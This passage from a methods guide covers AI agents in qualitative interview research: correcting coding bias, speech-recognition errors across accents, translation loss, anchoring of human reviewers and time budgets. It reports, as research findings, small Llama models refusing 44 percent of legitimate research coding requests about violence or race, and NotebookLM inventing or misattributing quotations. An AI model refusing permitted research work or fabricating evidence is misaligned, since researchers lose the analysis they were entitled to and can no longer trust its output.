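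A random human-coded sample can correct this. Someone codes a random selection of passages from each group without seeing the agent's labels. Counting a mark as 1 and no mark as 0, the team subtracts the agent's label from the human's for each passage and takes the average. It then adds that average to the agent's figure for the whole group:

corrected share = agent's share in all passages + average (human − agent) in the sample

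Among permanent workers, the agent misses 4 mentions in every 100 passages, so the corrected share is 36 + 4 = 40 percent. Among temporary workers, it misses 12, so the corrected share is 28 + 12 = 40 percent, and the gap between the groups disappears. The team has to calculate the correction separately for each group, because a single average would add 8 points to both figures and leave the gap unchanged. The team should therefore decide which groups it will compare before it draws the sample.

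A real sample will not contain exactly 4 and 12 missed mentions. With 100 passages per group, the standard error of the correction is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 100), or about 2.0 points, for permanent workers and √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or about 3.2 points, for temporary workers. The correction alone therefore gives the gap between the groups a standard error of about 3.8 points. The team could easily end up with a corrected gap of 3 or 4 points in either direction. From a sample of this size, the team can conclude that the original 8-point gap is unreliable, but not that the two groups are equal.

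The agent is still useful. If the team used only the 200 human-coded passages, the standard error of the gap would be about 6.9 points, compared with a little under 5 for the corrected estimate. Halving the uncertainty of the correction would take 400 human-coded passages per group, which is nearly all of them. In a bigger study, people would need to code a much smaller share of the passages, because the number they need to code hardly grows with the total.

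Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and two newer methods generalize it. Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to other results, such as regression coefficients, and gives valid confidence intervals even if the agent codes badly, although bad coding makes them wide. Design-based supervised learning also lets researchers give some passages a higher chance of human coding than others, but they must set and record those chances in advance, so they cannot reuse whatever passages a reviewer happened to look at. The home-care team could have people code more of the temporary workers' answers, or more of the passages on which its agents disagreed, and weight the results accordingly.

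Both methods assume that the human codes are correct. If the human coders also overlook the temporary workers' cautious wording, the corrected figures will be wrong in the same way.

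## Cultural context in transcription, translation and interpretation

A human-coded sample corrects an agent's count only if the human coders have an accurate record of what people said. Software has usually transcribed an interview before anyone codes it, and has sometimes translated it too. Oluka and Mashau, in *Preserving Participant Meaning in AI-Mediated Multilingual Qualitative Research*, point out that a seemingly minor change at one stage can affect all the later ones. Meanings tied to a particular place or group are most at risk, because the software's training data often contain little from that place or group.

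### Whose words the software gets wrong

Speech recognition software identifies the sounds in a recording and chooses a probable sequence of words to match them. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words people said. This measure treats all words alike, so a missing "the" counts as much as a missing "not."

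In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) examined how transcription errors affected meaning. They ran CrisperWhisper, a version of OpenAI's freely available Whisper model, on five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from the English cities of Bradford and Leicester, nine of whom had a Punjabi language background. Each man wore a microphone in a quiet room, so a recording made in a care worker's kitchen would probably be harder to transcribe.

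About 10 percent of the transcribed content was wrong. Most errors were substitutions, in which the software wrote a different word or phrase from the one spoken. Of these, 88.5 percent changed the meaning, though sometimes only slightly, as when "didn't know" became "don't know." The software was unreliable with place names and religious terms. It turned "Gurmukhi," the script Sikhs use for Punjabi, into "good monkey," and once turned "Bradford" into "Brazil."

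Nonsense like "good monkey" alerts a reader to a mistake, but the more dangerous errors sounded like the original and made sense while meaning something else. They made up 26.5 percent of the substitutions, or about three for every minute of speech. One man said that he did look at something, but the transcript had him saying that he didn't. In the home-care study, a similar error could reverse a worker's answer to the main question, whether they went to work ill.

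Speech recognition is often worse for people who don't speak the standard variety of a language. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested five systems on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers. Error rates were higher for utterances that left out "is" or "are," as in "She happy," which a regular rule of African American English allows. Larger or better-trained versions of the same systems made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of the dialect.

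Current systems also perform very differently across speakers and languages. The figures below come from three papers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares ethnic groups and accents, and *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tests commercial dictation systems. In *InterView-C*, Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues (2026) transcribed German survey interviews with nine systems. Each row compares one system on two kinds of speech, but the rows use different recordings.

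| System | Word error rate on easier speech | Word error rate on harder speech |
|---|---|---|
| WhisperX | 6.6% for interviewers | 12.0% for the people they interviewed |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% for white speakers | 8.5% for Black speakers |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.5% for US accents | 19.0% for Indian accents |
| GPT-Live | 14.0% on average without Urdu | 19.7% for Urdu |
| Gemini | 11.8% on average without Urdu | 51.8% for Urdu |

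Gemini had the lowest average in the test until the researchers included Urdu. A team therefore learns little from a general ranking and should try several systems on a few recordings from its own participants.

Newer systems have not consistently narrowed these gaps. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. Some of the latest systems still had a gap of 10 percentage points on scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech, though these figures are close to worst cases because the comparison used the accents with the most errors. Metzger and colleagues also found a reason why the problem persists: only 12 of the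 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports took any account of accent diversity.

Speech recognition that is less accurate for some speakers can also create a false difference between groups, like the one in the Rohingya study. If the software garbles more of what temporary workers say because more of them are migrants, a human-coded sample will correct the result only if the coders listen to the recordings.

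A voice agent may also change how people talk. Mojarad and Tang cite research in which African Americans adjusted their speech so that software would recognize it. A participant who does this in an interview changes some of their own wording before transcription begins.

### Invented text, lost answers and laughter

Schrottenbacher and colleagues found that how a system processes a recording can matter more than which model it uses. WhisperX, which first cuts the recording into stretches of speech, had a word error rate of 8.0 percent across all speakers. The same Whisper model had a rate of 44.5 percent when it processed whole recordings with its default settings. It also inserted about 24 passages an hour, each of five words or more, that nobody had said, compared with about one an hour for WhisperX. By default, Whisper uses the text it has just produced to guide what comes next, so it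 can keep repeating a phrase through a silence.

This matters for qualitative interviews because people fall silent when a question is painful or needs thought. A careful human transcriber would write "long pause" or "unclear." CrisperWhisper produced words for 57 of the 69 passages that Harrington and colleagues could not make out, and it skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

Transcription systems tend to miss very short answers. Every system that Schrottenbacher and colleagues tested missed at least 13 percent of the one-word lines in the transcripts, mostly "yes," "no" or a point on a scale. If an interviewer asks Marta whether she told anyone about the lost shifts, her "no" may be the most important word in the interview.

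The software is even more likely to leave out hesitation. Only one of the nine systems, in its word-for-word mode, transcribed most of the "ums" and similar sounds, and none of the others caught more than 30 percent. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites research showing that people speaking a second language use such sounds more than twice as often as native speakers. An "um" can therefore mean that a care worker doubts what she is saying or is just looking for the English word, and a researcher who has only a transcript without the "um" cannot consider which.

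A transcript needs to record laughter in the right place. *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research* (2026) describes a comedy transcript that marked the audience's laughter after the wrong line, and the model then explained why that line was funny. Marta laughed just before she repeated her manager's kind words. If the transcript placed her laugh at the end of her answer, an agent might conclude that she found the loss of her weekend shifts amusing. A model that works from the recording could avoid this mistake, though it would still have to interpret the laugh.

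Automatic transcription is still worth using. *Halving transcription time* (2025) found that producing corrected AI transcripts of 12 interviews took a researcher 54 to 77 percent less time than typing them from scratch would have. All the participants spoke standard German, so a team working with a dialect will probably save less time.

Correcting a transcript is hard because reading a phrase makes a listener more likely to hear it. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues describe, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns, although the audio was good. Harrington and colleagues had extensive phonetic training and still missed several errors in their first rounds of checking. For passages that the findings depend on, a reviewer, ideally from the same area as the speaker, should listen to the audio before looking at the transcript.

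### When a literal translation changes the finding

In the Rakai district of Uganda, people living with HIV use two Luganda words for psychological distress. *Okweraliikirira and Okwenyamira*, a study based on interviews there, explains that okweraliikirira means worry or apprehension, while okwenyamira literally means being in thoughts, or having deep or many thoughts. Participants generally described a progression in which okwenyamira was the more severe state. An English reader could assume the reverse from these translations, because a person deep in thought may be content.

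A literal translation would therefore reverse the order. An agent coding the English text could file the most distressed people under "reflection," and a reviewer who read only the English would not notice the error. A clinic that relied on the results might then offer counseling to the wrong patients first.

The team could add a note to the codebook, but a note written for Rakai may not work elsewhere. *Cognitive interviewing to assess and adapt three measures of mental health symptoms*, also from Rakai, observes that people in many cultures speak of "thinking too much" when distressed. The meaning of the phrase varies from place to place.

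*From Words to Worlds* (2026) classifies this kind of error as literalization, in which the translation keeps the surface meaning and loses the conventional one. It also lists neutralization, which replaces something culturally specific with a generic expression, and pragmatic shift, which changes politeness or the apparent relationship between people. Kinship terms are a common source of neutralization. Urdu has separate words for a father's mother (*dādī*) and a mother's mother (*nānī*), but English uses "grandmother" for both. In a study of who looks after children while their mothers work, the translation would lose the difference between help from a woman's own family and help from her husband's. Translating into Urdu may be no safer. In *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), models writing stories in Urdu often chose the wrong kinship term, which the researchers think is consistent with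 models working through English concepts.

Mistranslating a small word can distort an answer as much as mistranslating a rare one. For *The why, how, and what of indicator-based monitoring of nature-based solutions*, researchers translated interviews with DeepL software. They noticed that their Spanish-speaking participants tended to end an answer with "¿no?", as an English speaker might add "right?" The software could treat this as a negation and reverse the answer's meaning. A co-author who spoke all three of the study's languages first checked the translations, and the team then compared them with the original transcripts.

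How often translation loses meaning depends on the languages and the model. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2025) found in *Proverbs Run in Pairs* that models translated proverbs well between languages with similar cultural backgrounds. They also found that automatic quality scores were inadequate for judging the results, so a team still needs to ask a speaker of the language even when the score is good. In *PerCul* (2025), several models were 6.6 to 14.5 percent less accurate at answering questions about Persian stories after GPT-4o had translated the stories into English. Some of the translations were correct but lost a cultural meaning, such as the importance of respecting bread. GPT-4o is old, and newer models probably translate better, but even a better translation might not convey why respecting bread matters, and an English-speaking coder would still need someone to explain it.

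An interviewing agent's questions can have the same problem. While preparing a survey for *RealityTest* (2026), a French-speaking researcher noticed that automatic translation had removed the conversational tone from the material, so the team adjusted its prompts. In an interview, an overly formal question may make Marta more guarded, and an overly familiar one may offend an older colleague.

The best protection is often to translate after coding. *TB Stigma and Stigmatization Experienced by People with Tuberculosis*, a study in Jakarta, coded its interviews in Indonesian and translated only the material needed for the English report. *Between Hope and Skepticism* followed much the same order in Persian. An analysis agent can also work in the original language, and the *PerCul* results suggest that it may do better that way even if most of its training data are in English. However, colleagues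 who don't speak the language cannot check the codes, so the team needs at least two people who do.

### Explicit acts and inferred states

Coding can lose cultural meaning even when the text is accurate and in English. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, from January 2026, tested seven models on 567 ethnographic descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The models had to reduce each thick description to a thin one by judging 115 features, such as whether the ritual was a funeral, whether people danced and how much discomfort they felt.

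Mean F1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the model and the prompt. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B shared the top score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.39. The models were better at explicit acts than at inferred states. The best ones scored above 0.60 on the purpose of a ritual and on movements such as dancing, but below 0.30 on psychological discomfort and emotional arousal. A reader usually has to infer how mourners felt, even when the text states that they sang all night.

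These scores mostly measure agreement with a single expert, who coded nearly all of the 115 features, so some of the models' "errors" may be readings that another anthropologist would accept. For a separate set of six features, all about people acting in unison, each text had two independent coders, who agreed only moderately (kappa 0.57). Ambiguity does not explain all of the models' errors, however, because the human coders agreed almost perfectly on whether people sang together (kappa 0.92), while the best model reached an F1 of only 0.75 on that feature.

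The prompts included definitions but left out worked examples, which usually help. Two of the seven models were very small, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The study therefore shows what a researcher would get with little preparation. A researcher with a good codebook and a model from late 2026 would probably get better results.

Perplexity Sonar, which can search the web, received only the name of the ritual, the culture and the details of the source, not the text. It did significantly better on European rituals than on those from anywhere else, a result that is less likely than the others to change soon. The researchers think it found richer information about Europe online. If so, web access helps an agent least with communities that outsiders have written little about.

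### Whether a model is unsure where experts are

An agent would be easier to supervise if it were uncertain about the same passages that experts disagree on. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this happens, using 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and families. After expert translators had translated the interviews into English, six anthropologists, economists and investment specialists independently chose the most prominent values in each one from a standard set of ten basic human values, such as security. Their agreement was weak (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.389).

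Four open models received the same task with several different prompts. The best of them, Qwen3-30B, came fairly close to the experts at naming the top three values, though not at ranking them. Kostina and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty about each value by how much its answers changed between prompts. They then tested whether the answers varied most on the values that the experts disagreed about most. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.457 for Qwen3 and lower for the others. Answers from Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 also varied less than the experts' did, which suggests overconfidence.

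The study is small, and a model's response to a reworded prompt is not the same as a disagreement between an economist and an anthropologist. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat a model's consistent answers as evidence that a passage has one clear meaning.

All four models also found security more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues say the models may have noticed something the experts overlooked, or may have brought a bias from their training. Researchers cannot settle this from the transcripts alone, but they could ask the participants.

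### Firearm survivors and disabled students

Misreadings matter most when participants already have reason to expect them. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence in and around Washington, DC. Three Black women coded the interviews by hand, producing 11 final codes. The researchers then ran 118 experiments in which two of Meta's Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, generated codes for the same material.

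On average, only 10 percent of the machine's codes matched any human code. A program matched codes by comparing the meanings of their labels, so an unmatched code could still be valid. The researchers looked at some of the unmatched codes and thought "Racial Profiling and Police Bias" was probably justified, but "Gang Affiliation Codes" was not, because the passages it was based on were mainly about injuries and fights.

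The best run of each model captured all 11 human codes, but among thousands of others. The larger model's best run produced 6,968 codes. When the researchers used software to group these into 45 broader codes, only 4 of the 11 human codes still had a match. The smaller model's worst run focused on the men's use of words such as "get" and "like," treating their way of speaking as the subject of the interview.

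The models also refused 44 percent of requests on average. Content about violence, sex or race triggered their built-in safeguards, even though the prompts explained that the purpose was research. A racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal, even when the speaker did not mean it as an insult. Because the study was partly about violence and sexual risk, the refusals removed some of the accounts most relevant to it, which Zhu and colleagues call narrative erasure.

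Both models were tiny by late 2026 standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a leading model would behave. Zhu and colleagues chose them because they ran on affordable university hardware and kept the interviews private. Before using a local model, a team should test it on the most graphic passages in the data, and a person should code anything the model refuses.

In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (August 2026), Markelius, Dogan and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their participants were 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant designed to support them. A researcher with expertise in disability did a reflexive thematic analysis, and Claude followed prompts based on the six phases of the same method.

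Markelius and colleagues measured how similarly the two analyses grouped the students' statements, on a scale where 0 means no more similar than chance and 1 means identical groups. The themes scored 0.231. That is not evidence of failure in a reflexive analysis, and the changes in wording are more revealing. One student worried that robots might have unintended biases "like sexism, racism, and ableism." The human code kept the word "ableism," but Claude's code, "Concern about AI bias and discrimination," dropped it, although it is the most important word in a study of disabled people. Another student, who had anxiety, found the robot's hand movements overwhelming, and Claude turned this personal account into a claim about "anxious users."

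These examples come from only six statements, the three with the most similar codes and the three with the least similar. One researcher rated them all, and some of the ratings are debatable. When a student complained that the robot had cut off their questions, the human code was "Lifelike" and Claude's was about the interruption. The researcher gave Claude a low rating for interpretation, but its code arguably captures the complaint better. The human analyst had watched the videos, though, so she may have seen something that wasn't in the transcript.

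The two studies differ in too many ways to show a trend, but some of their failures are harder to spot than others. Anyone could spot a refusal or a list of 7,000 codes, but "discrimination" in place of "ableism" looks like competent coding, and a reviewer will notice the change only by going back to the student's own words.

### What a better model could fix

Several of these failures should become rarer. Developers can train speech recognition on more dialects, although Metzger and colleagues' results suggest that this won't happen without deliberate effort. Better settings already prevent most invented passages. Larger models will probably follow a long interview in dialect more reliably, and developers can adjust safeguards that wrongly classify research requests as harmful. An instruction to keep participants' own terms might have preserved the word "ableism."

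Other failures come from knowledge that is not in the text. Suppose a care worker says that nobody has called in sick "since the spring." Her colleagues know that the agency dismissed three people that spring after they took sick leave, so she sees no need to explain. Even a very capable model cannot recover this context unless another participant mentions the dismissals or the team adds a note about them. Someone would first have to realize that the note was necessary.

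The interviewer's relationship to the speaker also affects what ends up in the transcript. If a former care worker interviews Marta, Marta may say "you know how it is" and stop there. The interviewer understands the answer, but anyone else reading it, including an agent, would learn almost nothing from it. The interviewer can write down what she understood, preferably the same day, and attach it to the transcript as her interpretation.

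What people leave unsaid is the hardest thing to interpret. If some of the workers in a study have no work permit, perhaps none of them will mention permits, and an agent will find nothing on the subject to code. A local researcher might recognize that silence and understand how it affects everything else the workers say about their manager. She might also be wrong, since people leave things out for many reasons.

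A stronger model could make such gaps harder to notice. It may fill in "since the spring" with a persuasively written explanation that would be reasonable in most workplaces, such as a new sick-pay policy. A reader who doesn't know the agency would have less reason to doubt this explanation than a small model's clumsy one.

Human researchers misread unfamiliar cultures too. *Intercept evidence from foreign language communications* describes a secret recording of a person cutting heroin in a kitchen, who used a Vietnamese idiom in frustration as the block crumbled. A human translator rendered the idiom too literally, which caused significant confusion in court. In the ritual study, the human coders often overlooked features that were present, and in the set with two coders they missed about half on average. A visiting researcher with little time and little knowledge of the language may well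 understand less than a good model does. It therefore makes sense to compare an agent with the people a study would actually employ, and a team can improve on both by involving people who know the place.

### Who should interpret

A local researcher can catch errors at every stage, from a misheard street name to an unexplained silence. For *Living in the shadows*, a Zimbabwean-Venda migrant in South Africa interviewed other Zimbabwean-Venda migrants. The researcher also transcribed the interviews, translated those in Tshivenda and went back to the recordings whenever a meaning was unclear. Where an idiom mattered to the analysis, the article keeps the original or explains it, so readers who know the language can judge the translation.

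This arrangement relies heavily on one person, and colleagues who don't speak the language are unlikely to notice that person's misunderstandings. Being local is also a matter of degree. A university graduate from the capital may know little about home-care workers in a mining town. People may also hide from a neighbor what they would tell a stranger. *Planning and conducting cross-cultural qualitative research* recommends that teams from outside work with one or more language assistants and cultural brokers, who explain customs and assumptions as well as words. Two brokers with different positions in the community, such as a union member and a supervisor, are better than one. Brokers are most useful before the codebook is final, when their objections can still change what the agent looks for.

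Bilingual reviewers have a narrower task, and more teams can afford them. In *WHO guidelines on physical activity, sedentary behaviour, and sleep*, a study in Mongolia, Microsoft's Copilot translated the interviews into English, and the bilingual first author checked every translation against the Mongolian transcript. This check was essential because the second coder did not know Mongolian. A reviewer who starts from a fluent draft may still accept too much of it, as Harrington and colleagues found with transcripts. The Jakarta team gained some protection against this by having the translations compared with the Indonesian originals by two nurses who had not made them.

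Some teams use back-translation, in which a second translator puts the text back into the original language for comparison. This catches omissions and grammatical mistakes, but a literal translation can easily pass. "Being in thoughts" would translate back into Luganda as okwenyamira, and the comparison would show no error. *Vulnerability and resilience in symbiotic interaction*, a study of older women in rural China who spoke the Hakka dialect, therefore added a second stage, in which a translator who knew Hakka culture checked whether key passages kept their emotional tone, their implications about relationships, and their metaphors, such as attributing suffering to "fate."

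Researchers who speak a participant's language can still misunderstand regional usage. *FAIR* (2025), an interview study of competitive programmers, used GPT-4o for translation and let coders consult the original text of key excerpts. In one Mandarin interview, a researcher from mainland China and a contestant from Taiwan were briefly confused because they used different terms for the same concept. Confusion over a technical term is easy to clear up, but a difference in how two regions express disapproval might go unnoticed.

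When no English word matches the original, the team can show readers the difficulty. In *‘Stay Curious’*, a German study of counseling in palliative care, the researchers translated "Geist" as "mental" in some passages and "spirit" in others, and kept the German word in brackets where it was relevant.

Only the participants know what they meant to say. Member checking means asking them whether an account of what they said or meant is right. A researcher might return a transcript, discuss a summary or present the proposed themes to a group. *Vernacular english literacy practices among language students using AI*, a study in Saudi Arabia, used member checks with selected participants and a bilingual expert's review of selected translated excerpts. Participants should see the account in their own language, because if they read it in English they may be checking the translation without knowing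 it.

People tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests, so a researcher should first ask Marta what she meant when she called her manager "very good about it," and only then mention the team's interpretation. An agent could send out the transcripts and collect simple corrections, such as a wrong name or a missing "not," but a person should discuss the interpretation.

Member checking has limits, however it is worded. Those who reply may be the most satisfied or the least busy, and researchers cannot contact participants in an anonymous study. A man who survived a shooting may not want to read about it again, so the consent form should let him decline this step in advance. Participants can judge an account of their own interview much better than a theme based on fifty interviews, most of which they have never seen. They may also reject an accurate interpretation because it is unflattering.

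Marta might also change her answer because, by the time a researcher calls her, she has her weekend shifts back and prefers to say that her manager really was supportive. The team should respect her wishes about what it publishes, but it does not have to conclude that she meant this the first time.

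## Reviewing the agent's analysis and recording who did what

Reviewers who start from a fluent transcript or translation tend to leave some of its mistakes uncorrected. Codes and themes are even harder to review, because a recording shows what a participant said but not which theme the answer belongs to. A methods section may still say only that "a researcher checked and approved the AI's output," though how well that check protects the findings depends largely on what the researcher had read before seeing the output.

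### Why approval may change little

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they are given. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of numbers rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimate the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. An agent's code is a much more sensible starting point than a number on a wheel, so a reviewer has better reason to stay near it.

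*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested how a language model's suggestions affect people doing labeling tasks with more than one plausible answer. The preregistered experiment collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers, some of whom worked alone while others saw suggestions in one of several formats. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People often adopted the suggested label, which significantly changed how common each label was. When the researchers tested models against these assisted labels, the models' scores rose.

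The invented example of 200 passages coded for "lost shifts" shows how large that last effect can be. Working separately, the agent and the person disagreed on 30 passages, and kappa was 0.48, which is moderate agreement. If the person had seen the agent's labels first and accepted them for 15 of those passages, kappa would have been 0.75, which is substantial agreement, although the agent's labels were the same.

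A model's suggestions can anchor experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators listed topics for a set of policy studies texts and then assigned those topics to the texts, with or without a model's suggestions. Unlike the crowdworkers, they worked faster with suggestions, but the suggestions also influenced their analysis. Over time they grew more comfortable with the suggestions and felt that these matched much of their own thinking. That feeling is hard to interpret, because someone who has just read a good suggestion cannot easily tell whether she would have thought of it herself.

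Neither experiment involved researchers analyzing interviews they had conducted themselves. A researcher who has talked to Marta for an hour already has an impression of her and may be harder to sway than a crowdworker, though a strong wish to finish 60 transcripts could have the opposite effect. The experiments are good evidence that seeing a model's answer first changes people's answers, but they don't show how much it would change the findings of an interview study.

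The closest evidence on qualitative researchers comes from Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, who had 18 of them analyze Reddit data with DeTAILS, a system in which a language model supports each phase of a thematic analysis. The participants said the system was useful and reduced their work, and their refined versions stayed close to the model's output. They may have stayed close because the output was good or because it anchored them, and we can't tell which without a comparison group that worked unaided. When the participants reflected on the analysis, they mainly checked the output and did much less to examine how their own position shaped the analysis.

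Some researchers now openly report that seeing a model's labels may have influenced their own coding. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a researcher open-coded a sample of survey responses before using a language model, but did the full coding with the codebook only after seeing the model's labels. The paper describes this as a possible source of contamination. The model still applied codes more liberally than she did, so she had not simply copied its labels, but the two may have disagreed more if she had not seen them first.

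### Ways of reviewing an analysis

A team can reduce anchoring by having people form their own view before they see the agent's. *Using LLMs in Qualitative Research* (Drader, Jain and Hyde, 2026) describes a team that coded every source by hand and wrote a codebook before any model received the text. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT then coded the same sources, and the team put all the codings side by side on a wiki page. Agreement between the models and the team gave the researchers some confidence. Where they diverged, a person reread the passage. This protects the human reading well but saves no coding time, because people still code every source.

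A researcher can save time by coding some transcripts by hand and reading the rest before opening the agent's results. She won't have a code for every passage, but she will remember that several people described kind managers and lost shifts, and will notice if the agent's themes leave this out.

Blind double coding takes less time. Someone codes a random sample of transcripts without seeing the agent's labels, and the team then examines the differences. The team can use the same sample to correct the agent's counts in a measurement study, or to reconsider its own reading in a reflexive one. The main weakness is that a sample can miss a mistake altogether. If an agent has misread 5 of 48 interviews, a random sample of ten has a 29 percent chance of including none of the five.

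A third procedure is to look for participants who contradict each theme. If the theme is that calling in sick leads to lost shifts, the reviewer looks for a worker who called in sick repeatedly and kept all her shifts. An agent can propose passages, but a person has to judge them, because a model asked for contradictions will usually supply some. The reviewer also has to search the full transcripts, not only the passages coded "lost shifts," because the agent may have filed that worker under "supportive manager."

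Finally, the team can trace each claim to its evidence. QRCA Views (2026), a magazine for qualitative research consultants, advises linking every claim to exact quotations and timestamps and asking which claims are weak. Software can check in seconds whether a quotation occurs in a transcript, but a person has to read what comes before and after it, because a genuine quotation can still mislead. For example, Marta's "very good about it" would pass an exact-match test even if it were misleadingly cited as evidence that managers support sick workers.

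| Procedure | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and coding by hand first | Missing themes, and plausible codes that don't fit the interview | Blind spots that the reader shares with the agent | Hours per transcript |
| Blind coding of a sample | Frequent errors, and codes that the agent applies too often or too rarely | Rare errors, and anything outside the codebook | A second trained person |
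| Searching for contradictions | Themes that claim too much | Themes that nobody proposed | Several hours per theme |
| Tracing claims to quotations | Invented, altered or misattributed quotations | Evidence that the agent left out | Minutes per quotation |

Tracing is the easiest procedure to automate and probably the most tempting to rely on alone, but only the first procedure lets the reviewer notice what the agent left out.

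Leaving all the reviewing until the end also has a drawback. The blog post *Exploring Agent-Assisted Qualitative Analysis* introduces informal experiments that varied how much a person took part in an agent's analysis. It observes that researchers often find out what matters by working with the data over many rounds, so their criteria for a good analysis change along the way. In its example, a study of why doctoral students think of leaving, one researcher might build the analysis around failing supervision and another around isolation, and neither would be wrong. A reviewer who first sees the material when the agent has finished has missed those rounds and will tend to judge the result by whether it is tidy and plausible.

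### A time budget for 60 interviews

Suppose the home-care team has 60 hour-long interviews, each with a transcript of about 9,000 words. Reading one takes 45 minutes and coding it by hand takes three hours. The analysis will have six themes and 80 quotations. The figures in this example are invented, and a team should replace the times with those from its own first few transcripts.

| Task | By hand | Agent with full review | Agent with quick approval |
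|---|---|---|---|
| Code 12 transcripts by hand | 36 hours | 36 hours | – |
| Code the other 48 by hand, or only read them | 144 | 36 | – |
| Set up, test and run the agent | – | 15 | 15 |
| Second researcher codes 10 of the 48 blind, at 2 hours each | 20 | 20 | – |
| Discuss the differences | 5 | 10 | – |
| Search for contradictions, at 3 hours per theme | 18 | 18 | – |
| Check the quotations, at 6 minutes each | 8 | 8 | – |
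| Read the agent's codes and summary | – | – | 10 |
| Keep the record | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| **Total** | **235** | **151** | **27** |

With a full review, the agent saves 84 hours, or 36 percent. That is worthwhile, but much less than studies of coding alone suggest. Salgado and colleagues cite a study in which language models cut the time for inductive coding by 81 percent with 80 percent accuracy. At that accuracy, someone still has to find the mistakes. Researchers in the workshops for *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) were similarly concerned that verifying a model's codes may take more effort than verifying a person's and leave them less confident in the result.

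A team under pressure will want to cut the 36 hours spent reading the other 48 transcripts. The report would look the same, since the quotations would still be genuine and the agreement figures just as good, but the team would know four-fifths of the interviews only through the agent. Dropping two of the themes or interviewing fewer people would be better.

The time budget depends on the size and purpose of the study. With 600 interviews, reading alone would take about 440 hours, and most teams would have to choose which transcripts to read. In a reflexive study of 60 interviews, the analyst would normally code everything herself, which would take about 210 hours, and skip the blind coding. An agent might then help only with the search for contradictions.

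### What Nesta and Stby found in practice

Two organizations have described reviewing this kind of output. In Nesta's *Six reasons why human-led qualitative research is safe from AI… for now*, two senior researchers compared manual coding in NVivo, an established program for qualitative analysis, with NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about uploaded documents. They drew on two projects about heat pumps, but only the smaller one allows a direct comparison, because they analyzed the same 24 hour-long interviews first in NVivo and then in NotebookLM. In the larger one, they coded 120 interviews by hand and gave a different 80 to NotebookLM.

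NotebookLM summarized the whole sample reasonably well but did much worse when the researchers asked how the six groups of consumers differed. It produced separate themes for every group, sometimes by presenting one person's remark as the group's view, and sometimes by attributing to one group an opinion that people had expressed throughout the sample. Telling it not to invent patterns helped but did not solve the problem. The 24 interviews included only about four people per group, so a careful human analyst would also have struggled to say much about differences, but could have declined to answer.

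The tool also attributed quotations to the wrong participants, and the researchers could not find some of its quotations in the transcripts. It sometimes treated understated approval, such as "not bad," as ambiguous or negative. The researchers caught these errors because they had conducted the interviews and already analyzed them, and they advise against using the tool on unfamiliar data. By the end they had a 60-page document of overlapping answers, which itself needed analyzing.

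Barnard, Han and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Collaborating with AI as a Team Member in Qualitative Research Analysis*. They work for Stby, a design research agency in London and Amsterdam, and reflect on six of its projects, which used GPT-4o, NotebookLM, and Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. In two client projects, NotebookLM drew emerging findings from the interview transcripts during fieldwork, and in at least one, the team used these findings to adjust the remaining interviews. This is efficient, but an early misreading can affect what later participants are asked.

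Barnard and colleagues consider invented content rare in NotebookLM because the tool answers only from the files it is given. This conflicts with Nesta's experience. The two teams may have used different versions or set different tasks, and neither counted the errors, so it would be unwise to assume that invented content is rare.

At Stby, researchers who had once analyzed material together began to prompt the AI alone, which some found isolating. A researcher who had done only part of the fieldwork also found it harder to judge whether the output was right. Everyone experienced what the team calls "AI overload," because the tools produced text faster than anyone could absorb it and deadlines seemed to get tighter. Junior staff used to learn how to handle data by searching transcripts for quotations. If an agent does all of that searching, the agency may eventually have fewer people who can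 tell when an agent is wrong. As a partial remedy, Stby has junior and senior researchers prompt the AI and check its answers together.

The team also had ChatGPT rewrite draft insights to make them shorter and more engaging. They treated this as editing, but the rewrites need checking too. "Some workers lost shifts after calling in sick" could easily become "calling in sick costs workers their shifts," which is livelier but claims much more. Researchers should trace quotations and claims to their sources after the last rewrite.

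Both accounts come from practitioners describing their own work, and neither includes an independent measure of quality. They are better evidence of how practitioners spend their time than of how accurate the tools are.

### When one model judges another

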